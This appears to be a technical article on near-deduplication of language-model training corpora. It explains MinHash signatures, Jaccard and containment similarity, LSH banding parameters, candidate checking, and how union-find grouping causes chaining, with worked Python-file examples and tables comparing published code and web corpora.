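# Near-deduplication of training files with MinHash and the repeated lines and blocks it leaves behind

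## Repeated text in training corpora and the levels at which it occurs

Developers of language models deduplicate their training corpora, which means they remove repeated text from the files a model learns from. The corpus for a model that writes software consists largely of source files from public code-hosting sites such as GitHub, while the corpus for a general model consists largely of web pages. Both contain a lot of repeated text. Some copies are exact, and others differ from the original by a few words or lines. The standard method, near-deduplication, estimates how similar whole files are, usually with a technique called MinHash, and keeps one or a few files from each similar group. Because near-deduplication compares whole files, it mostly leaves in place the functions and licence notices that recur in otherwise different files.

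Training a model on the same passage many times uses computation on text it has already learned and makes it more likely to reproduce that passage word for word. Repetition also distorts test results. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, found that copies shared between training and test files inflated some reported scores by up to 100%.

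### How copies arise

A GitHub user can copy a project in seconds, either by forking it, which creates a linked copy under their own account, or by downloading it and uploading it as a new project, which leaves no link. *A Dataset for GitHub Repository Deduplication* (Spinellis, Kotti and Mockus, 2020) identifies 10.6 million GitHub projects that are copies of others.

Projects also contain copies of other people's code. A library is "vendored" when its source files are kept in the project's own folders, even though a package manager could fetch them at installation. *DéjàVu*, a 2017 study of GitHub by Cristina Lopes and colleagues, found that only 6% of JavaScript projects had committed the folder in which the package manager npm stores libraries, but those projects accounted for almost 70% of all JavaScript files in the study (reprinted in co-author Máj's 2023 thesis, *Analyzing Large Code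 Repositories*). Copied libraries can also include other libraries. Much of the spread of freetype, a font library, came from projects that had copied in the game framework cocos2d, which includes it.

Templates and code generators produce repeated code without anyone copying it by hand. The starter template of PhoneGap, a framework for mobile apps, appeared unchanged in 1,746 projects. When Lopes and colleagues drew 20 random pairs of similar but non-identical Python files, 17 were start-up code from the web framework Django. The sample is too small to estimate a percentage, but it shows what such pairs tend to look like. Many projects also begin every source file with the same licence header, a comment that states who owns the code and on what terms others may use it.

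Past versions of files are another source of copies. Some newer corpora include all of them so that a model can learn how programmers change code. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured 306 public repositories (each a project's files and their recorded history) and found that the history of a typical one holds the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code.

The causes of repeated text on the web predate language models. *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (Broder, Glassman and colleagues, 1997) listed mirror sites, software documentation, lists of frequently asked questions and legal documents among the pages that appear unchanged in many places. Other pages differed only in formatting, contact details or site-specific links. The word sequences that recurred on the most pages were nearly all machine-made, such as the shared headers and footers of automatically generated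 pages.

### Five levels of repetition

These causes produce repeated passages of very different sizes, and a method that finds one size can miss another. The five short Python files below contain one example of each size. The lines with equals signs are labels, and the remarks in angle brackets stand for text that repeats file A.

```
=== A: shop/stats.py ===
# Copyright 2021 The Shop Authors. MIT License.
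import math

def mean(values):
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)

def log_range(values):
    return math.log(max(values) - min(values))

=== B: shop-fork/stats.py ===
<every character as in A>

=== C: game/vendor/stats.py ===
# Copyright 2022 The Shop Authors. MIT License.
<every other line as in A>

=== D: weather/report.py ===
import csv

def mean(values):
    total = sum(values)
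    return total / len(values)

def load(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return [float(row[0]) for row in csv.reader(f)]

=== E: plot/axis.py ===
import math

def ticks(values, step):
    width = max(values) - min(values)
    return math.ceil(width / step)
```

| Level | What repeats | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | The entire content, character for character | A and B |
| Near-copy of a file | Most of the content | A and C, which differ in one digit |
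| Block | A contiguous run of lines, such as a function or a licence header | The function `mean` in A and D |
| Line | A single line | `import math` in A and E |
| Token sequence | A run of tokens, which may start or stop in the middle of a line | `max(values) - min(values)` in A and E |

A token is the smallest unit a program splits text into. In code, it is a name, a number, an operator or a bracket, so the sequence in the last row has nine tokens. Language models split text differently, often into fragments of words, so their token counts differ from these.

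Smaller repeated units are weaker evidence of copying. File B can only be a copy of A. The function `mean` in D may be a copy, or a second programmer may have written the same obvious three lines. Python programmers write `import math` independently whenever they need the library. Removing B therefore loses nothing, but removing every repeated line from a code corpus would break almost every file in it.

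### Exact deduplication and its limit

An exact duplicate is a file whose content is identical to another's. A program can find exact duplicates in one pass over the corpus, without comparing every file with every other. It runs each file through a hash function, which turns content of any length into a number of fixed length (128 bits for the widely used MD5), and looks for that number in a table of earlier results. Identical files always have identical hashes. If the number is already in the table, the program drops the file; if not, it keeps the file and adds the number. Two different files could share a hash by accident, but Lopes and colleagues, who used MD5 on 428 million files, judged such accidents too unlikely to skew their results.

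Exact deduplication misses files that differ by even one character, because a good hash function gives nearly identical inputs unrelated hashes. The MD5 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with 9e107d9d, but with a full stop added to the sentence, it begins with e4d909c2. In the example, exact deduplication removes B and keeps C, although C differs from A by a single digit in a comment.

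Exact deduplication misses files that differ only slightly. Chopra gives the example of a file, `utils.py`, that programmers have edited 30 times in five years. Each version is about 95% identical to the one before, but no two versions share a hash, so exact deduplication removes none of them. Allamanis examined ten code datasets whose makers had already taken steps to remove exact file copies. In the six that consist of whole files, between 4.7% and 24.8% of the files were still surplus near-copies. In one large JavaScript dataset, most of the near-copies were different versions of the same file or configuration files with different settings.

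Developers can make hashing more tolerant of small differences by cleaning the text first. For *DéjàVu*, Lopes and colleagues removed comments, white space and punctuation, counted how often each remaining token occurred, and hashed the list of counts. This "token hash" is the same for A and C because it excludes the licence comment, where the year differs. It also excludes differences in layout, which can be large. One Python file in the study grew tenfold when somebody replaced its tabs with spaces. But token hashes still differ when files vary in ways that the cleaning doesn't remove, as they would if the programmer of C had also renamed `total` to `subtotal`.

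### Measuring partial overlap

Near-copies call for a measure with degrees, in place of a yes or no. The usual choice begins by turning each file into a set of shingles, where a shingle is a run of n consecutive tokens. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, a paper of 1997, illustrates the idea with two short texts: "a rose is a rose is a rose" and "a rose is a flower which is a rose". With shingles of two words, they become the sets

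S = {a rose, rose is, is a}

T = {a rose, rose is, is a, a flower, flower which, which is}

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number found in either:

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T| = 3 / 6 = 0.5

Jaccard similarity ranges from 0, for sets with nothing in common, to 1, for equal sets, and the order of the sets does not affect it. A file is a near-duplicate if its similarity to another file exceeds a threshold that the developer chooses, commonly 0.7, 0.8 or 0.85.

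Containment divides by the size of one set only. It is the share of one file's shingles that also occur in the other:

C(S in T) = |S ∩ T| / |S| = 3 / 3 = 1

C(T in S) = |S ∩ T| / |T| = 3 / 6 = 0.5

Here the order does matter. Everything in the first text recurs in the second, while only half of the second recurs in the first.

The Jaccard similarity depends on the length of the shingles. For the same two texts, it is 0.6 with single words and about 0.43 with three-word shingles. Longer shingles capture more word order but are more sensitive to small edits, since changing one token can alter up to n shingles of length n. A set records each shingle only once, however often it occurs. The first text has seven two-word shingles, but only three are distinct. A file that contains the same function five times therefore looks much like a file that contains it once, so the comparison largely overlooks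 repetition within a single file.

When a short text sits inside a long one, containment can be high while Jaccard similarity is low. If all 100 shingles of a small file recur in a file with 1,000, the containment of the small file is 1 and the Jaccard similarity is 0.1. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports an example from a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918. A search for near-duplicates at a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 removed only 0.225% of the corpus. A later containment test on 2,944 sampled documents found 180, about 6%, that were at least half contained in the training portion. The near-duplicate search is approximate and may have missed some pairs above the threshold, but partial overlap of this kind mostly falls below it.

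Broder introduced both measures, under the names "resemblance" and "containment", to deal with duplicate web pages. The search engine AltaVista had collected some 30 million documents, and comparing all pairs would have taken about 10¹⁵ comparisons. Broder instead kept a small random sample of each document's shingles and estimated the overlap from the samples alone, which was the origin of MinHash. With a threshold of 50% resemblance, Broder and colleagues sorted 12.3 million of the documents into 3.6 million groups. Of these groups, 2.1 million contained only identical pages and held 5.3 million documents. The other 7 million documents were in groups that mixed exact copies with similar pages, which hashing whole documents could not have assembled. The method was first used to tidy search results and find substitutes for dead links, and was applied to training corpora much later.

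### The scale of copying in public code

The *DéjàVu* figures describe GitHub around 2016 and remain a useful measure of how extensive copying can be. *DéjàVu* analysed 428 million files in four languages. It excluded forks, so its counts leave out the copies that forking creates. It used three progressively looser tests: matching file hashes, matching token hashes, and SourcererCC, a tool that matched files whose tokens were at least 80% similar regardless of order.

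| Language | Files (millions) | Distinct by file hash | Distinct by token hash | No match at 80% similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 | 60% | 56% | 30% |
| C and C++ | 61.6 | 27% | 23% | 13% |
| Python | 31.6 | 29% | 27% | 19% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Across all four languages, 85 million files were distinct by file hash, so about 80% were surplus copies. The paper's abstract gives the share as 70%, which does not match the paper's own counts. Without JavaScript, the share falls to about 58%.

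The token hash adds little to the file hash, reducing the 85 million distinct files to 77 million. The similarity test then found that about 33 million of those 77 million files, or 42%, had at least one close match among the rest. Exact hashing thus removes most of the bulk with very little computation, but near-copies remain common in the files that are left.

Trivial files account for little of this duplication. The empty file was the most frequent, with close to 2.2 million occurrences in Python alone, but excluding files with fewer than 50 tokens raised the share of distinct files by at most two percentage points in any language. Copies are also common in popular projects, so filtering out abandoned or amateur ones would leave many in place. Among the 10,000 projects with the most stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", 44% of JavaScript files and 41% of C and C++ files were copies,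 though only 9% of Java files were.

*DéjàVu* counts files, so it leaves out the function that A shares with D. Evidence on blocks from the same period is thinner and less consistent. In a review of earlier work, Lopes and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Roy and Cordy of twenty open-source systems, in which exact copies of blocks affected 15% of C files, 29% of C# files and 46% of Java files. They also cite Heinemann and colleagues (2011), who looked for code from 22 widely used Java frameworks in 20 other Java projects and found none in 11 of them. The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the conflict. Heinemann and colleagues counted only blocks of at least 15 statements that a project shared with one of the frameworks. Gabel and Su, as cited by Chopra, found that code is largely redundant at the scale of one to seven lines.

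## Computing MinHash signatures and finding similar files

A program can quickly compute the Jaccard similarity of two files, but a large corpus contains far too many pairs to compare them all. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a pool of 12.7 billion documents left after exact deduplication. They form about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. MinHash replaces each file with a signature, a short list of numbers, so that a program can compare signatures instead of whole files. LSH banding then finds the few pairs of signatures worth comparing.

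### From a file to its signature

The program first normalises the text so that trivial differences do not affect the comparison. In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a corpus from about 85 million GitHub repositories. Before comparing files, they converted them to lower case, removed accents and standardised white space. For *The Stack*, a code corpus from the open BigCode project, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) split files into tokens at every character other than a letter or digit. This discards operators and brackets, so `a + b` and `a - b` become the same two tokens. Files that stay in the corpus keep their original text.

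The program then forms the shingles. Split this way, with `log_range` counted as one token, file A from the earlier example has 29 tokens and 25 five-token shingles. The first two are "Copyright 2021 The Shop Authors" and "2021 The Shop Authors MIT". File C has a different year, which changes only these two. The files therefore share 23 of their 27 distinct shingles, and their Jaccard similarity is 0.85.

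Next, the program uses k different hash functions to turn each shingle into k numbers. For each function, it keeps only the smallest number across all the file's shingles. These k minima, in a fixed order, are the file's MinHash signature, which has the same length regardless of the file's size.

Hashing the text of each shingle hundreds of times would be slow, so programs usually hash it once, to a number x. They then compute the k values as (ax + b) mod p, where p is a large prime and each function has its own random a and b. Chenghao Mou describes this method in *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (2023). The deduplication tool for graphics processors described in *SEDD* (2025) saves more time with a rolling hash, which computes each shingle's hash by updating the previous one.

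### Why the minima estimate similarity

Take two files with shingle sets A and B, and a hash function that puts all shingles in a random order without ties. Let x be the shingle with the smallest hash in the union of A and B. Every shingle in the union has the same chance of being x. If x occurs in both files, it supplies the minimum of both, and the minima agree. If x occurs in only one file, it supplies the minimum of that file, while every hash in the other file is larger, so the minima differ. The minima therefore agree exactly when x is a shared shingle:

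P(min h(A) = min h(B)) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = J(A, B)

As a small example, we can number the six two-word shingles in Broder's two texts about roses, S and T, from 1 to 6. Each hash function multiplies a shingle's number by a constant and keeps the remainder after division by 7.

| Shingle | ×1 | ×2 | ×3 | ×4 | ×5 | ×6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a rose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2: rose is | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
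| 3: is a | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 4: a flower (T only) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 5: flower which (T only) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 6: which is (T only) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Minimum for S | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Minimum for T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The signatures agree in three of six positions, which gives an estimate of 0.5, the true similarity. The estimate is exact only because each shingle has the smallest hash value under just one of the six functions. The first three functions alone would have given an estimate of 1/3.

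In general, each hash function is a trial that succeeds with probability J, and the estimate is the share of successes among k trials. Its standard error is

√(J(1 − J) / k)

With J = 0.7 and k = 256, the standard error is 0.029, so about 95% of estimates fall between 0.64 and 0.76. With 128 hashes the error is 0.041, and with 9,000 it is 0.005. Halving the error takes four times as many hashes. The error does not depend on the length of the files, so a few hundred numbers can represent a file of any size.

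Another version of MinHash uses a single hash function and keeps the k smallest values. It takes less computation and is about as accurate, but it does not work with banding because its values do not line up position by position.

### Finding candidate pairs with LSH banding

Banding cuts each signature into b bands of r values. For each band, the program puts the file into a bucket that depends on all r values in that band. Two files that share a bucket in at least one band become a candidate pair, and the program skips all other pairs. In the rose example, three bands of two values would give S the bands (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 4), and T the band (1, 1) three times. The signatures agree in half their positions but in no whole band, so banding would miss the pair.

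The probability that two files with similarity s become candidates follows in five steps:

1. They agree in one position with probability s.
2. They agree in all r positions of a band with probability s^r.
3. They differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r.
4. They differ somewhere in every one of the b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
5. They agree in at least one whole band with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

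This probability follows an S-shaped curve in s, staying near zero for dissimilar files, then climbing steeply and levelling off near one. It passes about 63% at s = (1/b)^(1/r), a rough estimate of the similarity above which most pairs match in at least one band. Longer bands move the climb towards higher similarities because more positions have to agree, while adding bands moves it towards lower ones because a pair has more chances to match.

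Tu and colleagues used 255 hashes in 17 bands of 15, which puts that point at 0.83. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used 9,000 hashes in 450 bands of 20, which puts it at 0.74. The formula gives these chances of a match:

| True similarity | 17 bands of 15, one shared band needed | 17 bands of 15, three shared bands needed | 450 bands of 20, one shared band needed |
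|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 8% | under 0.01% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 46% | 2% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The table includes the middle column because Tu and colleagues sometimes required more than one shared band. They required one for Go, R and Rust; two for Java, C++ and shell scripts; and three for Python, JavaScript, C#, PHP and Ruby. With three required bands, a pair needs a similarity of about 0.88 to have an even chance of matching. Files A and C differ in only a single digit and have a similarity of 0.85, yet they would match 80% of the time with one required band and only 19% with three. In the actual pipeline, an earlier cleaning step rewrites licence notices, which might remove this difference. Requiring more bands reduces false matches but leaves many real near-duplicates in the corpus.

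Lee and colleagues swap the two letters. In their formula, 1 − (1 − s^b)^r with b = 20 and r = 450, b is the number of hashes per band and r is the number of bands. Mou copies the numbers into a table where B means bands and R means hashes per band, so the setting looks like 20 bands of 450 hashes. That setting would match two files with a similarity of 0.99 only about 20% of the time.

Many programs choose b and r automatically from a threshold and a number of hashes. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule, which adds the area under the curve below the threshold, representing false matches, to the area above the curve beyond the threshold, representing missed pairs, and picks the b and r that minimize the total. For a threshold of 0.8 and 128 hashes, the rule gives 9 bands of 13. *Zyda* (2024) and *MAP-Neo* (2024), which describe corpora for general language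 models, both report this setting. It catches 93% of pairs at a similarity of 0.9 but only 40% at 0.8, so a developer who sets the threshold to 0.8 will miss most pairs at that similarity. The rule also treats all levels of similarity as equally common, which they are not in any real corpus.

### Choosing shingle length, threshold and number of hashes

Short shingles produce false matches because they ignore word order. The lines `rate = total / count` and `count = total / rate` contain the same three names, so their similarity is 1 with single-token shingles and 0 with two-token shingles. The first version of The Stack used single tokens, and Mou reports that this matched many files whose true similarity was below the threshold. The share of such matches fell significantly when BigCode moved to five-token shingles.

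Longer shingles make the comparison stricter. In a file with L distinct shingles of n tokens, e isolated one-token changes lower the similarity to about (L − en) / (L + en). If L is 100, a single change leaves a similarity of 0.90 with five-token shingles and 0.77 with 13-token shingles. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without the shingle length. With five-token shingles, a file with 1,000 distinct shingles can have about 35 scattered changes before its similarity falls below 0.7, and about 22 before it falls below 0.8. With 13-token shingles, it can have only 8 before it falls below 0.8.

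The best shingle length also depends on how noisy the text is. Khan and colleagues tested MinHash on scientific articles that different programs had extracted from the same PDF files, and found that single words and a threshold of 0.5 gave the best balance of false and missed matches. Extraction errors break up long shingles, and articles on different subjects use different words. Source code has fewer such errors, and unrelated programs share much of their vocabulary, so the case for longer shingles is stronger there. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a study of multilingual web text, uses five-character shingles. Character shingles suit languages written without spaces between words.

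A lower threshold removes more files and finds more of the close copies. Tuning the bands for 0.7 moves the whole curve to the left, so the search misses fewer pairs with a similarity of 0.85. Mou observed this effect in experiments on The Stack. A lower threshold also allows looser matches. *Zyda* reports that most matches looked very similar at a threshold of 0.8, but at 0.4 they began to include the same content in different formats.

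Using more hashes makes the similarity estimate more accurate and the banding curve steeper. Lee and colleagues also tested 800 hashes, in 40 bands of 20, which catches 99% of pairs at a similarity of 0.9 but only 37% at 0.8. They needed 9,000 hashes to catch 99.5% of pairs at 0.8. They say they chose these numbers for very high recall (the share of true pairs that a method finds), and that settings that need less computation could give similar results. Most developers use between 100 and 300 hashes.

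BigCode changed its settings after the first version of The Stack, for which Kocetkov and colleagues used a threshold of 0.85 and removed 38.6% of the permissively licensed files and 53.7% of their volume. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* records a "stronger near-deduplication strategy" from version 1.2, and Mou lists five-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7. BigCode kept this shingle length and threshold for its model SantaCoder and for The Stack v2. *Granite Code Models* (2024), on a family of code models from IBM, also reports a threshold of 0.7. *K2-V2* (2025), on an open general model with 70 billion parameters, uses 13-grams, as is common for web corpora.

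| Source | Text | Shingle | Hashes | Bands × hashes per band | Threshold | Check on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Web | 5 words | 9,000 | 450 × 20 | 0.8 | True Jaccard similarity, then edit similarity |
| Kocetkov and colleagues (The Stack v1) | Code | 1 token | 256 | – | 0.85 | True Jaccard similarity |
| Mou (later BigCode corpora) | Code | 5 tokens | 256 | – | 0.7 | None |
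| *Granite Code Models* | Code | – | – | – | 0.7 | True Jaccard similarity |
| *Zyda* | Mixed | 13 words | 128 | 9 × 13 or 32 × 4 | 0.8 or 0.4 | – |
| *MAP-Neo* | Mixed | – | 128 | 9 × 13 | – | – |
| *K2-V2* | Mixed | 13-grams | 128 | – | – | – |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | Web | 5 characters | 112 | 14 × 8 | 0.8 | Similarity estimated from signatures |
| Tu and colleagues | Code | 5 tokens | 255 | 17 × 15 | One to three shared bands | None |

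The two largest differences in this table are between web text and code. Web corpora tend to use a similarity threshold near 0.8, and several use 13-word shingles, which limits matches to close copies. The code corpora that state a shingle length use at most five tokens, and BigCode has lowered its threshold from 0.85 to 0.7. The exception is the corpus by Tu and colleagues, which has no explicit threshold but, for Python and JavaScript, is deduplicated about as strictly as if the threshold were near 0.9.

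### Checking the candidates

Banding produces some candidate pairs whose similarity is below the threshold. A developer can accept them all or check each pair before removing anything. Checking takes time in proportion to the number of candidates. It can reject false matches but cannot recover pairs that banding missed, so a developer who plans to check can use looser bands, which miss fewer pairs.

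The check that takes the least compute reuses the signatures to estimate each candidate pair's similarity. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* keeps a pair only if this estimate reaches 0.8. With 112 hashes, the standard error at that threshold is about 0.04, so roughly 15% of pairs with a true similarity of 0.76 still pass. Computing the true Jaccard similarity from the shingles removes this error. *Granite Code Models* does this for every pair in a bucket, and *Olmo 3* also verifies its matches this way.

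Edit similarity goes a step further and takes the order of the whole text into account. Lee and colleagues define it as

EditSim(x, y) = 1 − EditDistance(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one token sequence into the other. They required a true Jaccard similarity above 0.8 and then an edit similarity above 0.8. The second test makes a difference when two files contain the same passages in a different order. Their shingle sets are nearly equal, but one text takes many edits to turn into the other. For code this may be too cautious, since a file whose functions somebody has rearranged teaches a model little that is new.

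Edit distance is also slow to compute, and in the worst case the time grows with the square of the file length. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a pipeline that removes exact duplicates, uses MinHash as a fast prefilter, and then compares candidates by token-level edit distance. For very long documents and highly repetitive clusters, the pipeline sometimes skips the edit-distance comparison and removes the lower-ranked files. Reflection accepts some false matches so that it can run the pipeline often.

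BigCode instead dropped the check. It was necessary with single tokens, but five-token shingles produced few enough false matches that treating every candidate as a duplicate saved time and gave the best-performing models in Mou's experiments. The result comes from one corpus, and Mou advises developers to look at their own duplicates before doing the same.

### The cost at billions of files

The time needed to compute signatures grows in proportion to the amount of text, and the work is easy to split across machines because each file's signature is independent of the others. Mou's team deduplicated 1.4 terabytes in just under four hours on rented machines with a budget of $15 an hour, for a total of less than $60. Even with 9,000 hashes, Lee and colleagues used only about 41.5 kilowatt-hours to deduplicate C4, a web corpus with some 360 million documents. Training their larger model on it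 took between 5.6 and 5.9 megawatt-hours, over 130 times as much.

Storage is more of a problem. Tu and colleagues' 255 values of 64 bits take up 2,040 bytes per file, or about 13.5 terabytes for the 6.6 billion files they compared. Keeping only one 8-byte key for each of the 17 bands would reduce this to 0.9 terabytes. A signature of 9,000 8-byte hashes takes up 72 kilobytes, about 32 times the size of an average C4 document.

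Comparing fewer files with each other reduces the computation. Tu and colleagues compared only files with the same extension, which misses few duplicates because a copied file usually keeps its extension. *Olmo 3* divided its 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts of about equal size and deduplicated each separately, which removed 24% of the documents. If documents were assigned to parts at random, two near-duplicates would land in the same part only once in 32 cases, so most isolated pairs would survive, but a group of 1,000 copies would shrink to 32. *K2-V2* instead deduplicated 99 snapshots of the web together, so that any repetition in training would be deliberate.

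LSHBloom, by Khan and colleagues, saves space by replacing the usual index of band values and their source files with one Bloom filter per band. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a band value, the program computes several positions from it and sets the bits there to 1. To look up a value, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the value is new, and if all are 1, the value was probably added before, although other values may have set those bits. LSHBloom looks up each band of an incoming file this way and marks the file as a duplicate if any band has a match in its filter.

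The filters add false matches but, apart from that, leave the banding curve as it was. If each of the b filters errs with probability p, the chance that at least one errs is

1 − (1 − p)^b

and each filter needs n · ln(1/p) / (ln 2)² bits for n files. For 10 billion documents, nine bands and a total error of one in 10 billion, this comes to 590 gigabytes. Khan and colleagues put the conventional index at 46 terabytes.

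Khan and colleagues also measured both methods on 39 million academic documents. The conventional index took over 200 gigabytes and 37 hours, while LSHBloom took 11 gigabytes and three hours, with nearly the same accuracy. LSHBloom saves space because of its design, but much of the time saved comes from better programming. They report that rewriting one hashing function in a faster language made LSHBloom 11 times as fast. Their projection for larger corpora contains an error. It gives the conventional index 277 terabytes for 5 billion documents and 555 for 100 billion, but at the measured size per document, 5 billion would need about 28 terabytes, and 277 terabytes would hold 50 billion.

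A Bloom filter does not record which earlier file produced a match, so a developer who uses LSHBloom cannot check the candidates. The developer also cannot choose which copy to keep, because the first file to arrive stays. This is a drawback for a code corpus, where the developer may prefer the original project to its copies.

### Spot-checking the matches

False matches are easy to find because they are among the files that the program matched. The checker samples removed files, computes the true Jaccard similarity of each to its closest partner in the group, and reads both files. Mou plotted these similarities for whole clusters, with a line at the threshold, to see how many files fell below it. A few pairs just below the line are normal, but many pairs far below it suggest that the shingles are too short or that the band settings match files too easily.

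Some matches look wrong despite a high similarity. Much of the near-duplicate text that Lee and colleagues found in C4 was machine-written and differed only in names, places and dates, such as two flight advertisements for different airports. Similarly, two configuration files may differ only in their settings. These matches are correct, and the developer has to decide whether the differences are worth keeping.

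Very short files need separate attention. A file with ten tokens has six five-token shingles, and changing a token in the middle alters five of them, so the edited file's similarity to the original is 0.09. A file with fewer than five tokens has no such shingles. Kocetkov and colleagues removed files with fewer than ten tokens before deduplicating.

Missed pairs do not appear in the output, so the checker has to search for them. The checker can take a sample of the files that stayed in the corpus and compare each with the whole corpus under much looser bands, such as 32 bands of 4. Sampling random pairs would not work, because almost none are duplicates. The checker then computes the true similarities and counts the pairs above the threshold that the original run missed. The banding formula predicts how many there should be. With 17 bands of 15, where one matching band is enough, banding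 should miss about 54% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8. A much higher rate points to a mistake in the program, such as swapped values of b and r. Some missed pairs do no harm, because a third file that matches both brings them into the same group.

Lee and colleagues used a quicker check. They plotted the similarities of all candidate pairs under two settings, one tuned for a similarity of 0.8 and the other for 0.9. The counts in both histograms fell off at about the same low similarity, so they concluded that they had found most near-duplicates above their threshold. The argument is reasonable but indirect, since a pair that never became a candidate appears in neither histogram.

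All these checks measure success by Jaccard similarity, so they cannot find copies that have little word-for-word overlap. Finding those requires labels from human readers. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) created such labels in NEWS-COPY, a dataset of 27,210 articles from American newspapers of 1920 to 1977. Local papers reprinted stories from news agencies, often in shortened form, and the scanning software added errors. Papers printed a story within a few days, so the annotators could go through every front-page article from four days and find all copies of each. They counted two articles as duplicates if both came from the same original, however much an editor had cut.

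The study scored each method by the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the method's groups agree with the annotators'. A score of 100 means full agreement, and 0 is the score expected by chance.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| MinHash-style hashing with LSH | 73.7 |
| Full comparison of shingles | 75.0 |
| Neural network that turns each article into a vector | 91.5 |
| The same, with a second network that rereads the closest pairs | 93.7 |

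Hashing scored 1.3 points below the full comparison of shingles, so estimation and banding caused little of the loss. The main weakness was the overlap measure. True duplicates in the test set had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23 with five-word shingles, and 19% of them shared no run of ten words. Every threshold in the table of published settings is far too high to catch such pairs.

Khan and colleagues ran an easier test on scientific articles, in which the copies were either truncated or extracted by different programs. MinHash found between 70% and 90% of the duplicates and made few false matches.

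MinHash probably misses fewer copies in code corpora than NEWS-COPY suggests, because copied code has no scanning errors. But small edits can also greatly lower the similarity of short files. If the programmer of file C had renamed `total` to `subtotal` as well as changing the year, C's similarity to A would have been 0.39 instead of 0.85, though a reader would still call C a copy.

Neural methods could find more of these, but they would need a lot of computation. Silcock and colleagues deduplicated 10 million newspaper articles in just under 12 hours on one graphics card. At that rate, the 6.6 billion files of *UltraData-Code* would take almost 11 months on one card, or a few days on a hundred. The search for similar vectors would add to this, because its running time grows faster than the number of files. Tu and colleagues compute a vector for every file in eleven languages, but they use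 the vectors to select files by content, not to deduplicate them. The network Silcock and colleagues used also processes only the first 512 tokens of each text, which in a source file may cover little more than the licence header and the imports.

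## Grouping matched files and choosing which copy to keep

The search for near-duplicates produces a list of matching pairs. A widely copied file can appear in thousands of pairs, so a program groups the matched files before removing any. It then applies a rule to choose which files in each group to keep in the corpus.

### From pairs to groups

Most pipelines treat files as points in a graph and draw a line between any two that match. A connected component contains all the files that a path of such lines joins, however long the path. Lee and colleagues grouped web pages this way. Programs often find the components with a procedure called union-find:

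1. Every file starts in a group of its own.
2. The program takes the matching pairs one at a time and looks up the groups of both files.
3. If the two files are in different groups, the program merges the groups.

Once all the matched pairs have been processed, the groups are the connected components, regardless of the order of the pairs. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web pages, reports a run in which 196,575 of 1,077,804 documents had at least one match. These formed 82,679 groups, and keeping one document from each removed the other 113,896.

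A group can contain files that are not similar to each other. Suppose that a file has 100 distinct shingles, and that each new version replaces 15 of the original ones with new text. The first three versions then have these similarities:

J(version 1, version 2) = 85 / 115 = 0.74

J(version 2, version 3) = 85 / 115 = 0.74

J(version 1, version 3) = 70 / 130 = 0.54

At a threshold of 0.7, versions 1 and 3 do not match, but both match version 2. All three therefore go into one group, and a program that keeps one file per group drops two of them. This is called chaining. If the edits continue like this, the eighth version shares no shingles with the first but is still in the same group.

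If every link in a chain of matched files has a similarity of at least t, two files m links apart have a similarity of at least 1 − m(1 − t). With t = 0.7, that guarantees 0.4 after two links and 0.1 after three, but nothing after four. Exact duplicates don't lose similarity along a chain, because two files identical to a third are identical to each other. This difference is part of why the blogger nelhage, in *Made of Bugs*, calls approximate deduplication trickier to reason about than exact matching.

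Most groups are too small for long chains. Lee and colleagues found that the majority of groups in the web corpus C4, 1.8 million, were pairs. But 280 groups had more than 5,000 members, and the largest had 250,933 pages. A group of that size can come from one template filled in with different names, in which case all its pages resemble each other, or from chaining, in which case some may not. Either way, keeping one page from the largest group removes the other 250,932. A developer can tell which kind a large group is by sampling pairs of its pages and computing their similarity.

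Unchecked candidates make chaining worse because a single false match merges two whole groups. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) treated any two web pages that shared a band as duplicates. With their settings, two pages with a similarity of 0.4 match about 0.9% of the time. Two groups of 20 pages have 400 pairs between them. If each pair had a similarity of 0.4 and matched independently, the chance of at least one match would be 97%. The true chance is lower, because pages in the same group share most of their shingles and tend to match or miss together, but it grows with the size of the groups. Checking the true similarity of each pair before grouping removes these false links, but it doesn't break up chains of real matches, such as the three versions above.

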